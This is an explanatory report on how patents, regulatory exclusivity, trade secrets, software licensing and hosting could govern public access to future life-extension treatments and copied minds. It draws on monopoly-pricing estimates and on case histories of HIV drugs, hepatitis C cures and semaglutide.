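# Corporate control of life-extension and mind-copying technology: patents, trade agreements and public access

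## The technologies and the rights that can restrict them

Companies and laboratories are trying to slow human ageing with drugs and gene therapies. A much smaller group of researchers hopes to one day copy a mind by scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. If a company comes to own either technology, legislators, health ministries and funders will face the question of who gets it, when, and on what terms. The answer depends partly on cost, since some treatments are expensive to make no matter who makes them. The rest depends on a few legal rights, and one technical arrangement, that let an owner stop others from making, copying or using what it has.

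A life-extension treatment is a drug, gene therapy or procedure meant to slow or reverse ageing itself, rather than a single disease that comes with age. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing as a whole in humans. One candidate, partial reprogramming, briefly switches on genes that return old cells to a younger state without erasing their cell type, and it has reached an early trial in people. A treatment that works will almost certainly reach patients as a medicine, under the same kinds of patents and the same regulators as a cholesterol drug, so the record of existing medicines is a fair guide to it.

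A brain emulation would be a computer model, built from a detailed brain scan, that reproduces how that brain works. A copied mind would be a running emulation of a particular person. None exists, because although researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, no one has an adequate scan of a human brain. Companies do sell digital replicas, which imitate a person using writing, voice or recordings rather than a brain scan. A copied mind would be software on somebody's machine, so the software industry is a better guide than the drug industry to how it might be controlled. It is only a loose guide, because no court or company has yet had to apply software rules to a program that might be a person.

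### Five ways to keep others out

A patent is a right to stop others making, using or selling an invention. While Biro's patents on the ballpoint pen were in force, a rival needed a licence, meaning the owner's permission, to make one. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a patent generally lasts 20 years from the day of filing and applies only in countries where the owner has applied and a patent office has agreed. It ends early if the owner stops paying the renewal fees or a court strikes it down. Once the patent ends, anyone may use the invention.

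A patent's term runs from filing, not from first sale, so years of testing use up part of it, and some countries extend the term to make up for the delay. A company that never files in a small or poor country has no patent to enforce there. Many countries refuse patents on computer programs and on methods of medical treatment, as opposed to medical products. Surgeons in those countries might therefore be free to copy a technique that rejuvenated tissue, even if the gene therapy it relied on was still under patent.

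Data exclusivity is a period in which a drug regulator may not approve a generic, meaning a copy, on the basis of the trials the original maker had to run before selling the drug. Outside that period, a generic maker can ordinarily rely on those trials and avoid the expense of repeating them. In the United States the period lasts five years for a drug with a new active ingredient and 12 for a biologic, the class of medicines that includes gene therapies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* (2019). The European Union is changing its terms. The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) gives the new terms as eight years of data protection and then one year in which no copy may go on sale, with extensions possible. Most of the new provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical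 Legislation adopted* (2026) from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines.

Under data exclusivity, a rival could in theory repeat the trials and apply with its own data, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the expense tends to make the right as effective as a full monopoly. This would be even more true for ageing, where a convincing trial might take many years. American law also has a stricter form, marketing exclusivity, which blocks even a rival with its own data. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years of it, but only for the disease in question, so it would be less useful to a company that first won approval for a rare condition with the aim of treating ageing later.

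The US drug regulator, the FDA, explains in *How can I better understand patents and exclusivity* that exclusivity may or may not run at the same time as a patent. The two can expire years apart. Suppose a company files a patent application on a gene therapy against ageing in 2026 but, because ageing takes so long to measure, wins American approval only in 2041. Under American law, the patent would expire in 2046, five years after approval, while the therapy's twelve years of exclusivity would run from approval to 2053. Even the maximum five-year extension for testing delays would carry the patent only to 2051. A ministry that checked only the patent would therefore expect copies years too soon.

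A trade secret is commercially valuable knowledge that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. The recipe for a soft drink is the usual example. The law forbids stealing the recipe or leaking it in breach of a promise, but a rival chemist may buy a bottle and work the recipe out. Protection has no fixed term and lasts until the secret gets out. For a gene therapy, the secret is likely to be the many small manufacturing adjustments that make a batch come out right, which a generic maker may still lack after every patent has expired.

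Copyright protects a program's code as written. A person who buys a word processor may not copy it beyond what the owner allows, and the licence accepted at installation can add other limits, such as use on only one computer, no resale, or no use once a subscription lapses. Protection begins when the programmer writes the code and needs no registration. WIPO stresses that it covers only expression, so a competitor may write a different program that does the same job. Many companies therefore sell only object code, the version a machine can run, and keep the source code, which a programmer can read, as a trade secret. A program that employees write for an American company generally stays in copyright for 95 years from publication, but the buyer's permission usually ends much sooner, when the contract says so or when the buyer breaks it.

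Hosted software, such as web email, runs only on its owner's computers. The customer sends requests and receives replies but never holds a copy of the program, so the owner hardly needs a legal right to prevent misuse. Access lasts as long as the owner provides it, subject to the contract and consumer law, and can end because the company closes the service, raises the price or goes bankrupt. An expired patent leaves a published description, and a program on an old disk still runs, but users of a closed service have nothing left to run. Hosting would probably be the most important means of controlling a copied mind, since whoever owned the computers would decide whether the copy ran at all.

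### The bargain behind patents

Governments grant inventors a temporary monopoly, called a patent, in exchange for giving the public the invention and a written description that lets others reproduce it. WIPO argues that without patents, competitors who had spent nothing on research could copy inventions freely, and inventors would tend to keep their discoveries secret. In medicine, the heavy expense is testing. Hickey and Ward (2024), in *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing*, report that drug patents are usually justified by manufacturers' need to recoup the cost of research and clinical trials, and that they usually raise prices above what competition would allow.

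Courts sometimes invalidate patents that claim more than they teach others to make. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. The drug company Amgen had identified 26 such antibodies by their exact sequences, but it claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on the protein and blocks it. Its rival Sanofi said this could include millions more. Amgen offered two methods for finding the others, which the court called "little more than two research assignments". The justices unanimously found the broad claims invalid. They also said that a patent need not describe every version of an invention and may leave a skilled reader a reasonable amount of experimenting to do.

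The ruling is relevant to patents on ageing treatments, though no court has yet applied it to them. A company that finds one set of genes that makes old cells younger will be tempted to claim every set that does so. In the United States, such a claim would now be vulnerable to challenge unless the patent explained how to make and use the whole class, so a rival with a different set could compete.

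A treatment can also reach the market without a patent. *Patents, Biomedical Research, and Treatments* (Johnston and Wasunna 2007) gives the example of Jonas Salk's 1955 polio vaccine, which had none. A charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the work and did not expect its money back, so nobody needed a monopoly to recover the cost. American polio cases fell by roughly 90 percent in two years. But the lack of a patent does not guarantee access. In 1988 polio was still endemic in more than 125 countries and paralysed over a thousand children a day, although a cheap, unpatented vaccine had existed for decades. Johnston and Wasunna note that some countries cannot afford even a treatment sold at cost, and some lack the clinics or the political will to deliver one they can afford.

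### A patent as a power to set conditions

*Biotechnology, health and patents as private governance tools* (McMahon, 2020) draws attention to the control that patents give their owners, whereas most argument about patents is about money. A patent owner can refuse a licence, choose who receives one and set its conditions, and for 20 years hardly anyone outside the company reviews those choices. Aisling McMahon, a law professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, calls this private governance. She compares some inventions to a river on which everything downstream depends. Water law limits what the owner of the bank may do with the river, but patent law has few such limits. Governments seldom use the main one, the compulsory licence, which permits use of a patent without the owner's consent in return for payment.

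Patent holders can use this power for good ends. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre that grew out of MIT and Harvard, holds patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. In 2016 it announced that agricultural licensees may not build gene drives, which force a genetic variant through all later generations, or make sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year. Licensees also may not modify tobacco except for research or for making other products. The institute had consulted outside experts, but McMahon worries that nothing obliged it to, and that a company answerable to shareholders might set different conditions.

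Myriad Genetics held American patents on the isolated genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It sent cease-and-desist letters to laboratories that tested for these mutations, and nine stopped. Myriad's test cost about $2,200, and a patient who doubted the result could get a second test only from Myriad. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolated genes are not patentable, and competitors offered testing for $995. McMahon rightly does not attribute the whole price difference to the patents, since gene sequencing was also getting cheaper in those years. Falling sequencing prices do not as easily explain why patients could not get a second test from another laboratory.

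It is less clear how often owners behave like this. *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025), from ELSIhub, a centre for research on the ethics of genomics, cites the most thorough analysis to date, which found that patents were only one factor, and often not the most important, in blocking the flow of information among biomedical researchers. ELSIhub notes a more direct problem for patients, some of whom cannot get a test because its only provider does not accept their insurance. Bicudo (2022) objects to the vocabulary, arguing that private management is too narrow an idea to stand for governance as a whole. Even if this is right, McMahon may still have described a real power.

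McMahon (2025), in *Patents over 'technologies' related to how we treat, use, and modify the human body*, extends the argument to COVID-19 vaccines. Contracts between manufacturers and governments determined which countries received doses first, at what price, and in some cases whether a country could send its spare doses abroad. She also describes how owners combine rights. They may patent a new version of a drug, such as a slow-release capsule, as the old patent nears its end, a practice known as evergreening. They may also hold patents, trade secrets and copyright over different parts of one product, so a government that overcomes one of these rights can still be blocked by the others.

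McMahon's work also comes closest to the case of a copied mind. In *Patents, Governance and Control*, she asks whether European law would allow a patent on a "novel being", a non-human creation with something like consciousness or a will of its own. The European Patent Office has said that nobody can patent a human being, because this could amount to slavery. McMahon finds no rule that would refuse a patent on another kind of being merely because it was conscious. The owner of such a patent could decide who used the being and how. If the being agreed to work for someone the owner had turned away, the owner would probably sue that person, since the being would have no legal standing to be sued.

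A copied mind would not fit easily into patent law, because it would derive from an actual human being and would be a program, which European law does not treat as an invention in itself. Patents would more likely cover the scanner and the method of building the model, while copyright, licence terms and hosting would govern the copy.

Knowing which control applies does not tell a decision-maker how much harm it does or what to do about it. The questions that remain are best taken in this order:

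1. How many people would a monopoly price, the price that earns a sole seller the most, shut out?
2. What happened with HIV drugs, hepatitis C cures, weight-loss injections and gene therapies?
3. Who holds the rights to a given life-extension treatment?
4. What have software owners done with licences, locks and devices they no longer support?
5. Who would control a copied mind?
6. What do trade agreements, above all the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on minimum standards for patents and copyright, leave a government free to do?
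7. Which way of widening access suits the case?
8. Would unequal access concentrate power?

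## Estimating how many people a monopoly price shuts out

The share of people a monopoly price shuts out depends more on how unequal a country is than on how poor it is. If a small group earns far more than everyone else, a sole seller's most profitable price may be one that only that group can afford. *An Economic Justification for Open Access to Essential Medicine Patents* (Flynn, Hollis and Palmedo, 2009) shows how to estimate the number of people shut out from a table of incomes. A health ministry can use the same method for a treatment that does not exist yet, as long as it keeps in mind what the method leaves out.

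### Why the shape of demand matters

A demand curve shows how many people would buy a product at each price. Flynn and colleagues begin with a straight one, where 99 people would buy at $1, 98 at $2, and one fewer for each extra dollar. They assume that each unit costs almost nothing to make, which is close to the truth for many pills, so competition would drive the price towards zero and everyone would buy. A single seller earns the most by charging $50, which brings in $2,500 from 50 buyers, nearly all of it profit. At $51 it would take in a dollar less. The people who will not pay $50 go without, though together they would have paid $1,250. Economists call this amount the deadweight loss, the benefit lost when the price keeps out people who would have paid more than the product costs to make.

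The seller earns two dollars here for every dollar of benefit lost. That may be a reasonable trade if the profit pays for new inventions, and Flynn and colleagues treat it as roughly the average case behind ordinary patent rules.

They then draw a steeply curved line. The product is still worth about $5,000 to buyers in total, but each buyer in the queue would pay a tenth less than the one before, so a few would pay a great deal and most very little. The most profitable price is now almost $200. At that price, about 10 percent of the possible buyers get the product, and the deadweight loss is $1,835, almost the same as the profit. The seller has less money for research than with the straight line, and more people go without.

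Their appendix gives the general rule for demand curves of the form p = 1 − q^n, where p is the price and q is the share of people who buy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When n is 1 the curve is a straight line, and smaller values of n make it sag further below that line. The seller's most profitable price is n/(n + 1), and the deadweight loss per dollar of profit is (n + 1)^(1/n) − (n + 2)/(n + 1). The loss is 50 cents for the straight line and 58 cents when n is one half.

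### HIV drugs in South Africa and Norway

A patient who will die without a drug that has no substitute will usually pay as much as they can, so the demand curve for such a drug roughly follows the country's income distribution. Flynn and colleagues assumed that people would pay up to 5 percent of their income, which was about the most that the richest fifth of South Africans spent out of pocket on all medical care. They divided the 5.5 million South Africans with HIV evenly among ten income groups of 550,000 each. In 2000 the richest tenth of the population averaged $29,626 a head, more than 80 times the $362 of the poorest tenth. Flynn and colleagues then did the same for Norway, which had about 2,500 people with HIV and far more equal incomes.

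| Patients who can pay | South Africa: price per year | South Africa: revenue | Norway: price per year | Norway: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | $1,481 | $814.6m | $4,864 | $1.22m |
| Richest 20% | $396 | $435.6m | $2,683 | $1.34m |
| Richest 50% | $92 | $253.0m | $1,971 | $2.46m |
| Richest 80% | $46 | $202.4m | $1,468 | $2.94m |
| Everyone | $18 | $99.0m | $881 | $2.20m |

In South Africa the seller earns the most by charging $1,481 a year, which reaches 550,000 people. Cutting the price to $396 would double the number of patients to 1.1 million but nearly halve the revenue. In Norway the seller earns the most at $1,468, which reaches 80 percent of patients. A company could therefore charge nearly the same price in both countries for purely commercial reasons and shut out a fifth of patients in Norway and nine-tenths in South Africa.

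The deadweight loss, calculated by adding up what the excluded patients could have paid, is about $575 million in South Africa, or 71 cents for each dollar the seller earns, compared with 18 cents in Norway. Even the South African figure understates the harm, because a patient who can afford only $18 a year adds only $18 to the total, though that patient may die without treatment.

Flynn and colleagues' calculation assumes one price for the whole country, no insurance, almost no production cost and no substitute drug. It also assumes that HIV is equally common at every income and that rich and poor would spend the same share of their income on the drug. The paper states most of these assumptions itself. Some of them make the result look milder than it would be. HIV was somewhat more common among better-off South Africans, and rich people would probably pay more than 5 percent of their income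 to stay alive, so the seller had even less reason to cut its price. The price is also set at what the average member of a group can pay, so some people in the richest tenth could not afford $1,481 either. The assumption of no insurance, however, overstates how many people would be shut out in Norway, where everyone is insured and a company could in practice sell to every patient.

The estimate can also be sensitive to small errors in the income data. The same calculation for Peru gives a best price of $96, which reaches 40 percent of patients and earns $3.145 million. But a price of $382, which reaches only 10 percent, earns $3.135 million, so a very small error could move the estimate from 60 percent shut out to 90 percent. In a country like Peru, a ministry should report both figures. A ministry can be more confident in the estimate for Brazil, where the price for the richest tenth earns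 far more than any other.

### An imaginary treatment for ageing

Suppose a company sells a treatment that people must take every year to slow ageing. The company has no competitor in South Africa, and no insurer or government pays for the treatment. The method suits ageing better than HIV in one respect, because everybody ages, whatever they earn.

The *Income & Expenditure Survey 2022/2023* from Stats SA, the national statistics agency, puts average household income at R204,359 (rand) a year and total household income at R4.3 trillion, which implies about 21 million households. Using the same survey, Kirsten (2025) calculates in *Income and Expenditure Survey 2022/2023 Analysis for Industrial Policy* that the richest tenth of people receive 70 percent of income, the next three tenths 18 percent, the three tenths below them 8 percent, and the poorest three tenths 4 percent. For simplicity,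 this estimate assumes that these shares apply to households, and that each household buys one course a year and pays up to 5 percent of its income for it.

| Households that can pay | Price per year | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | R71,526 | R150.5bn |
| Richest 40% | R6,131 | R51.6bn |
| Richest 70% | R2,725 | R40.1bn |
| Everyone | R1,362 | R28.7bn |

The company earns the most by charging R71,526, which shuts out nine households in ten. The most arbitrary assumption, that households would pay 5 percent, doesn't affect that proportion. If every household would pay 10 percent, all the prices would double and the same households would be shut out. The breadth of the income groups also matters little. Even if the second-richest tenth earned the whole 18 percent of income that the three tenths below the richest share, a price low enough for the top two tenths would bring in only about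 half as much as a price for the top tenth alone.

The income figures are less certain. Kirsten also writes in the same paper that the top tenth control half of all household income, which conflicts with the 70 percent figure. If the true figure is half and the other groups share the rest in the same proportions, the high price still earns more, but only R107.5 billion against R86 billion, so a modest discount from an insurer or the state could reverse this. The survey also counts as income the rent that homeowners would pay if they were renting. According to Stats SA, this makes up about a third of income for the poorest tenth of households, and they cannot spend it on medicine. Some people therefore could not afford a price of R1,362.

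Production cost changes the answer more. If a course costs R3,000 to make, only the richest 40 percent of households could afford it, even if many companies sold it at cost. The monopoly would shut out 30 percent of households, and the production cost would shut out 60 percent. Licensing rival makers would help the 30 percent, but only a subsidy or a cheaper way of making the treatment would help the 60 percent. Without an estimate of production cost, this method can't show how many people a gene therapy's patent shuts out.

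A ministry in another country can repeat this calculation with its own figures. It divides the population into ten equal groups and multiplies each group's share of national income by the number of groups that could buy at that group's price. For the richest tenth in the South African example, this is 70 × 1. The company would choose the price that gives the largest result. Our World in Data's *Incomes across the distribution* uses World Bank surveys to give the income that separates each tenth from the next. These dividing lines are better than averages because everyone above the line can pay.

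### Insurance, a public buyer and tiered prices

With insurance, the price is limited by the insurer's budget rather than the patient's income. Suppose insurers paid nine-tenths of the bill for the richest 40 percent of households. The company could charge R61,310 and each household would pay only about R6,131. The company would then collect R516 billion a year, about 12 percent of all household income in the country. No insurer could pay that, so insurers would refuse to cover the treatment, restrict it to some patients or bargain for a lower price. Insurance helps the people it covers but can make things worse for people without it, who in this example would face ten times the price that would otherwise have reached the same 40 percent. Uninsured people were once the majority in many poorer countries. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2002 figure that patients in developing countries paid between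 50 and 95 percent of the cost of medicines themselves.

A government could prevent this exclusion by buying the treatment for everyone. In the imaginary case, the company expects R150.5 billion from selling only to the rich. If the government offered the same sum for enough courses to treat all 21 million households, the company would lose nothing as long as production was cheap, and the price would fall to about R7,150 a household. The exclusion therefore comes from charging everyone the same price, not from a shortage of money in the country as a whole. The offer would still cost 3.5 percent of all household income, which is a great deal for one treatment. To pay less, the government would need something to bargain with, such as the power to issue a compulsory licence.

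With tiered prices the company charges each group what it can pay. If it could charge all four groups in the table their own price, it would treat everyone and earn R215 billion, 43 percent more than it earns from the rich alone. In theory, companies should therefore want tiered prices as much as patients do, but a company cannot easily see what each customer earns, and people who buy at the low price can resell to people facing the high one. Flynn and colleagues argue that discounts inside a country tend to go to organised buyers, such as insurers and governments. If the company sold cheaply only to public clinics for the poorest three tenths, the middle six tenths would go without, because they earn too much to use the clinics and too little to afford the private price.

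Some companies vary prices between countries, as the makers of the weight-loss drug semaglutide have done. But a discount based on a country's average income does little for most of its people if the average is high only because of the richest tenth. HIV drug prices bore little relation to national income before generic competition and public campaigns brought them down. Flynn and colleagues also cite the antifungal drug fluconazole, which in 2000 cost $27.60 a unit in Guatemala and $12.20 in the United States.

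### What happened to prices in India

Until 2005, India granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so local companies freely sold copies of drugs that were still under patent in the United States. In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (2006), Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia used monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 to estimate how far buyers of quinolones, a family of antibiotics, switched between drugs when prices changed. They then simulated what would happen if patents forced the Indian versions of four quinolones off the market and left only the products of foreign companies.

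Without price regulation, the foreign companies' prices would have risen by 100 to 400 percent. India would have lost about $450 million a year, while the foreign companies gained about $53 million. With prices held at their old level, India would still have lost about $305 million, because buyers would have lost the Indian companies' products, which were easier to find in local pharmacies. If the foreign companies had improved their distribution enough to solve that problem, the higher prices alone would have cost India about $144 million. These estimates are rough, and the statistical uncertainty around the largest is more than half its size. But the predicted price of ciprofloxacin, about five times the actual one, is at least plausible, since in Pakistan, where fewer local companies competed, the drug cost about seven times as much as in India.

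Other drugs for the same condition can hold down the price of a patented one, as defenders of patents often argue, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that this worked only while competing companies sold the alternatives. Removing all four Indian products cost consumers more than twice as much as the combined losses from removing each one separately, because they had no alternative left to switch to. If one company held the rights to every treatment that slows ageing, having many treatments would protect patients very little.

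Prices did not rise steeply when India then introduced product patents. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, followed about 1,000 drugs up to 2011 and compared prices before and after each patent was granted. Prices rose by only 3 to 6 percent on average. Sales volumes hardly changed, and the average number of companies selling a newly patented drug stayed at about 14 or 15. Prices rose by about 20 percent for drugs that only one company sold when the patent system began.

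This does not refute the earlier prediction, which described what would happen if patents drove the copies out. India's law let companies that already made a drug keep making it if they paid a reasonable royalty. The government could also control prices or issue a compulsory licence. It seldom did either, but the possibility may have restrained companies. Chaudhuri and colleagues had expected regulation to limit the effect.

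Neither study quite fits a new treatment for ageing. Most of the drugs that Duggan and colleagues followed already had Indian makers, which the law protected. A new treatment would have none. The 20 percent figure is closer, and Duggan and colleagues suggest it may be a reasonable guide to future drugs. But a company that was already the only seller may have been charging a high price before it got its patent, so the rise may be smaller than the difference between a competitive price and a monopoly price.

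### The case that patents bring drugs sooner

The calculations so far assume that the drug is on sale, but often it is not. The cholesterol drug lovastatin reached Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its approval in the United States. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) traced 642 new drugs across 76 countries between 1983 and 2002 and found that 39 percent went on sale in ten countries or fewer.

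Their explanation is that somebody has to pay to open each new market. The first company to enter, whether the inventor or a maker of copies, may have to run local trials, win approval, set up distribution, tell doctors about the drug and persuade insurers to cover it. Without a patent, a second company can avoid most of these costs and take the sales, so nobody may want to be first. The money already spent on inventing the drug does not affect this decision. Even a country too small to affect anyone's research plans may therefore gain from granting patents.

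Cockburn and colleagues found that patent terms of 18 years or more cut the delay before a drug's launch by about 55 percent, compared with having no patents on medicines themselves. Strict price controls lengthened the delay by about 25 percent. The effects were similar in poor, middle-income and rich countries. Because countries that adopt strong patents may differ in other ways, they also used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the law from those differences, and the effects mostly grew larger. The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In their simulations, patents cut the time it took for a quarter of new drugs to arrive by anywhere from a little over a quarter to more than two-thirds, depending on the method. Kyle and Qian (2014), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Access to Innovation*, found that launch was unlikely without a patent, even where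 copies were legal, and that patented drugs cost more but also sold more.

India is again a partial exception, since Duggan and colleagues found little sign that new drugs arrived faster after 2005. India already had many companies able to copy drugs, and its new patents barely raised prices, so foreign companies had little extra reason to launch drugs sooner. Countries without such an industry have more to lose by refusing patents. Cockburn and colleagues note that they did not weigh faster launches against higher prices.

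A ministry can make a rough comparison by counting years of treatment. Suppose a patent brings the ageing treatment to a country three years after its first sale elsewhere and expires in year ten, when cheap copies reach everyone. If a tenth of the people can get the treatment at the monopoly price, they receive seven years of it before the patent expires, an average of 0.7 years across the population. Without the patent, the average is higher if cheap copies reach everyone before about year nine and a quarter. If the monopoly price serves 80 percent, as in the Norwegian example, copies would have to arrive before about year four and a half.

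A patent therefore looks worthwhile in a country with fairly equal incomes, but in a very unequal one, its value depends on how long copies would take to arrive. The wait might be long, since Cockburn and colleagues estimated that in a low-income country with neither patents nor price controls, almost nine years would pass before a quarter of new drugs arrived. A ministry that expects no local company to make copies has a serious reason to prefer the patent despite its high price.

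The comparison could be different for ageing treatments. Cockburn and colleagues found that drugs launched sooner in larger markets. A treatment that every adult might want would have a very large market, so companies might launch it even without a patent. They also found that patents of 12 years or less did not speed up launches, because about ten years usually pass between filing and approval. Long trials could leave an ageing treatment with just as little patent time after approval, and data exclusivity might then do more than the patent to bring the treatment to a country.

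## What happened with HIV drugs, hepatitis C cures, weight-loss injections and gene therapies

In the South African calculation, a sole seller did best by selling only to the richest tenth of people. Four real cases give an idea of how long that can last and what ends it. The wait in the table is the time from a treatment's first approval in a rich country until people on ordinary incomes could get it, either because the price fell or because a government or donor paid.

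| Treatment | Price under monopoly | Cost of production | Wait | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combination therapy | $10,000–$15,000 a year | Under $100 a year in bulk | About 8 years in South Africa | Indian copies, campaigning, donor money |
| Sofosbuvir (hepatitis C) | $84,000 a course | $68–$136 a course | Under 1 year in Egypt, 2 in Australia, 4 in Malaysia | Copies, licences, government purchase |
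| Semaglutide in India | About 10,000 rupees ($110) a month | $1–$5 a month | About 8 years, and only for those who can pay | Patent expiry |
| Gene therapies | $2m–$4m for one treatment | Perhaps $500,000 or more for some | About 2 years in England, no end yet in most poorer countries | Public insurers, mainly in rich countries |

### HIV drugs

From 1996, doctors in rich countries could keep people with HIV alive by combining three drugs. Odeh (2024) writes in *Rethinking the Pharmaceutical Knowledge-Economy* that the combination sold for $10,000 to $15,000 a year when it could have sold for as little as $100. The $100 figure partly reflects later prices. The cheapest copy on offer in early 2001 cost $350 a year, and the price fell below $100 only later in the decade, as several makers competed for large orders. But even $350 was only 3.5 percent of $10,000, the low end of the monopoly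 price.

The $350 offer came from Cipla, an Indian company run by the chemist Yusuf Hamied. In February 2001 he offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a combination of stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine at that price, and African governments the same combination for $600. Three different companies sold the original drugs, but India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, so Cipla could put all three into one pill. Where all three patents were in force, a manufacturer would have needed three licences to do the same.

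South Africa was then in court over its right to buy cheaper medicines. A 1997 law let the health minister set conditions for the supply of affordable drugs, including parallel importing, which means buying a company's own product in a country where it sells for less. In February 1998 the country's drug industry association and about 40 companies sued. They argued that the law gave the minister almost unlimited power to override patents, in breach of the constitution and TRIPS. The government replied that it wanted to import medicines, not abolish patents. The United States sided with the companies and put South Africa on a trade watch list, but eased its pressure in 1999 after AIDS activists repeatedly disrupted Vice President Al Gore's campaign events.

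The case reached the High Court in Pretoria in March 2001, a month after Cipla's offer. The judge admitted evidence from the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, so the companies would have to answer questions about their prices. Merck cut the African prices of two of its HIV drugs that month, and Bristol-Myers Squibb said it would not use its stavudine patent to stop copies in Africa. On 19 April the companies dropped the case and agreed to pay the government's costs.

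The withdrawal meant that the court never ruled on the legal question, and it did not bring treatment to patients. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government began treating people in public clinics only in 2004. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) attributes more than 330,000 lost lives to the delay. Meanwhile, patients had complained to the country's competition authority about the prices charged by GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim. The authority found against both companies in 2003, and they settled by licensing local companies to make generic versions. The complaint did more than the lawsuit to open the South African market, though it attracted far less attention abroad.

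Most patients in Africa could not have paid even $100 a year for life. Rich countries set up the Global Fund in 2002, and the United States began its own programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. Both bought mainly Indian copies. 2016 was the first year in which more than half of people with HIV worldwide were on treatment, 20 years after the combination became available. Price was not the only cause of the delay, because until 2015 the World Health Organization advised doctors to wait until a patient's immune system had weakened before starting treatment. By 2023 the Global Fund was paying less than $45 a year per patient for a newer and better combination.

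### Hepatitis C cures

Sofosbuvir cures most people with hepatitis C, a virus that slowly damages the liver, when they take it with one other drug for about 12 weeks. The American company Gilead won US approval for it in December 2013 and charged $84,000 a course, or $1,000 a pill. *Minimum Costs for Producing Hepatitis C Direct-Acting Antivirals* (Hill et al., 2014) estimated that a course would cost $68 to $136 to make on a large scale.

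Even the United States rationed the cure at its launch price. Many states paid for it under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, only once a patient's liver was badly scarred. *The Price of Sovaldi and Its Impact on the U.S. Health Care System* (2015), a US Senate Finance Committee investigation, found that Medicaid spent more than $1 billion on the drug in 2014, before rebates, and treated about 2.4 percent of enrollees with hepatitis C. The investigators concluded from Gilead's internal documents that the company had set the price to maximise revenue, knowing that a higher price would mean fewer patients treated.

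In the United States, competition brought down the price of hepatitis C cures while Gilead's patents were still in force. AbbVie won approval for its own cure in December 2014, and insurers made the two companies compete for their business. Gilead said its average discount would rise from 22 percent in 2014 to 46 percent in 2015. In 2017 AbbVie launched a newer cure at $26,400. This fits Chaudhuri and colleagues' finding on Indian antibiotics that alternatives hold down a price only when different companies own them.

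In September 2014 Gilead gave seven Indian companies voluntary licences to make sofosbuvir and sell it in 91 poorer countries at any price they liked, in return for a 7 percent royalty. Within about two years a course cost a few hundred dollars in India. The licences covered most of the world's poorest countries but left out many middle-income ones, including China, Brazil, Thailand, Malaysia, Ukraine, Turkey and Mexico. Most Thais could not afford Gilead's price, but the licences did not let the Indian companies sell their cheaper versions in Thailand, as they could in India and Indonesia. Gilead added Thailand, Malaysia, Ukraine and Belarus in August 2017, while Malaysia was preparing a compulsory licence. It has since licensed lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, for a similar list of countries.

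Egypt moved fastest and had the most to gain, since about one adult in ten was infected with hepatitis C. Its patent office had refused Gilead a patent on sofosbuvir, so local companies could make copies. The government began treating patients in October 2014, ten months after the American approval. It first paid a negotiated price of about $900 a course, then switched to local copies as they arrived. By 2018 these cost less than $100. Egypt then tested almost 50 million people in about seven months and has now treated roughly four million. In the United States, where the drug was invented, only about a third of people diagnosed with hepatitis C had been cured ten years after the launch.

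Australia left the patent in force and agreed to pay about A$1 billion over five years for as many courses of treatment as its patients needed. From March 2016, any adult with hepatitis C could be treated. About 90,000 people received treatment, at roughly A$11,000 each. In this deal, a company accepted the kind of lump-sum purchase that the last section described for a hypothetical ageing treatment.

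Low drug prices do not help people with hepatitis C who have not been diagnosed. The World Health Organization estimated that by 2022 only 36 percent of people with the disease knew that they had it, and 20 percent had received treatment.

### Semaglutide in India

Semaglutide imitates a gut hormone, which reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. The Danish company Novo Nordisk sells it as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. American regulators first approved it in 2017, but Novo Nordisk did not launch the injections in India until 2025, although it had sold a tablet version there since 2022. For most of that time, patients in India could not buy the injections at any price, even though India granted a patent. Cockburn and colleagues found that patents bring drugs to a country sooner on average, but this one did not do so in India.

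Novo Nordisk's Indian patent on semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, expired on 20 March 2026. Copies were on sale the next day because their makers had applied to the drug regulator in advance, and some had received clearance by January, according to Arab News' *Indian pharma launches low-cost Ozempic generics as patent expires* (2026). Natco Pharma announced the lowest price, 1,290 rupees ($14) a month, compared with a starting price of about 10,480 rupees for Wegovy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ozempic Copies at $14 in India as Novo Patent Expires* (2026).

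Few patients will pay as little as that. Natco's own pen, which is easier to use, was to cost about 4,500 rupees a month. The first copies to reach pharmacies started at $15 for one weekly dose, or about $60 a month, and the originals at $20 a dose. Barber and colleagues (*Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines*, 2024) calculated that semaglutide could be sold profitably for about $1 to $5 a month. The cheapest Indian copy still cost about three times the upper figure.

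Novo Nordisk cut its prices within two weeks. The price of the starting dose fell by 48 percent for Wegovy, which was the headline figure, and by 36 percent for Ozempic. Patients move to higher doses during treatment, and *Novo further cuts semaglutide prices as generics enter India* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the average cuts over a full course were 27 percent for obesity and 24 percent for diabetes. The company still kept its prices well above those of the generics and competed on its reputation.

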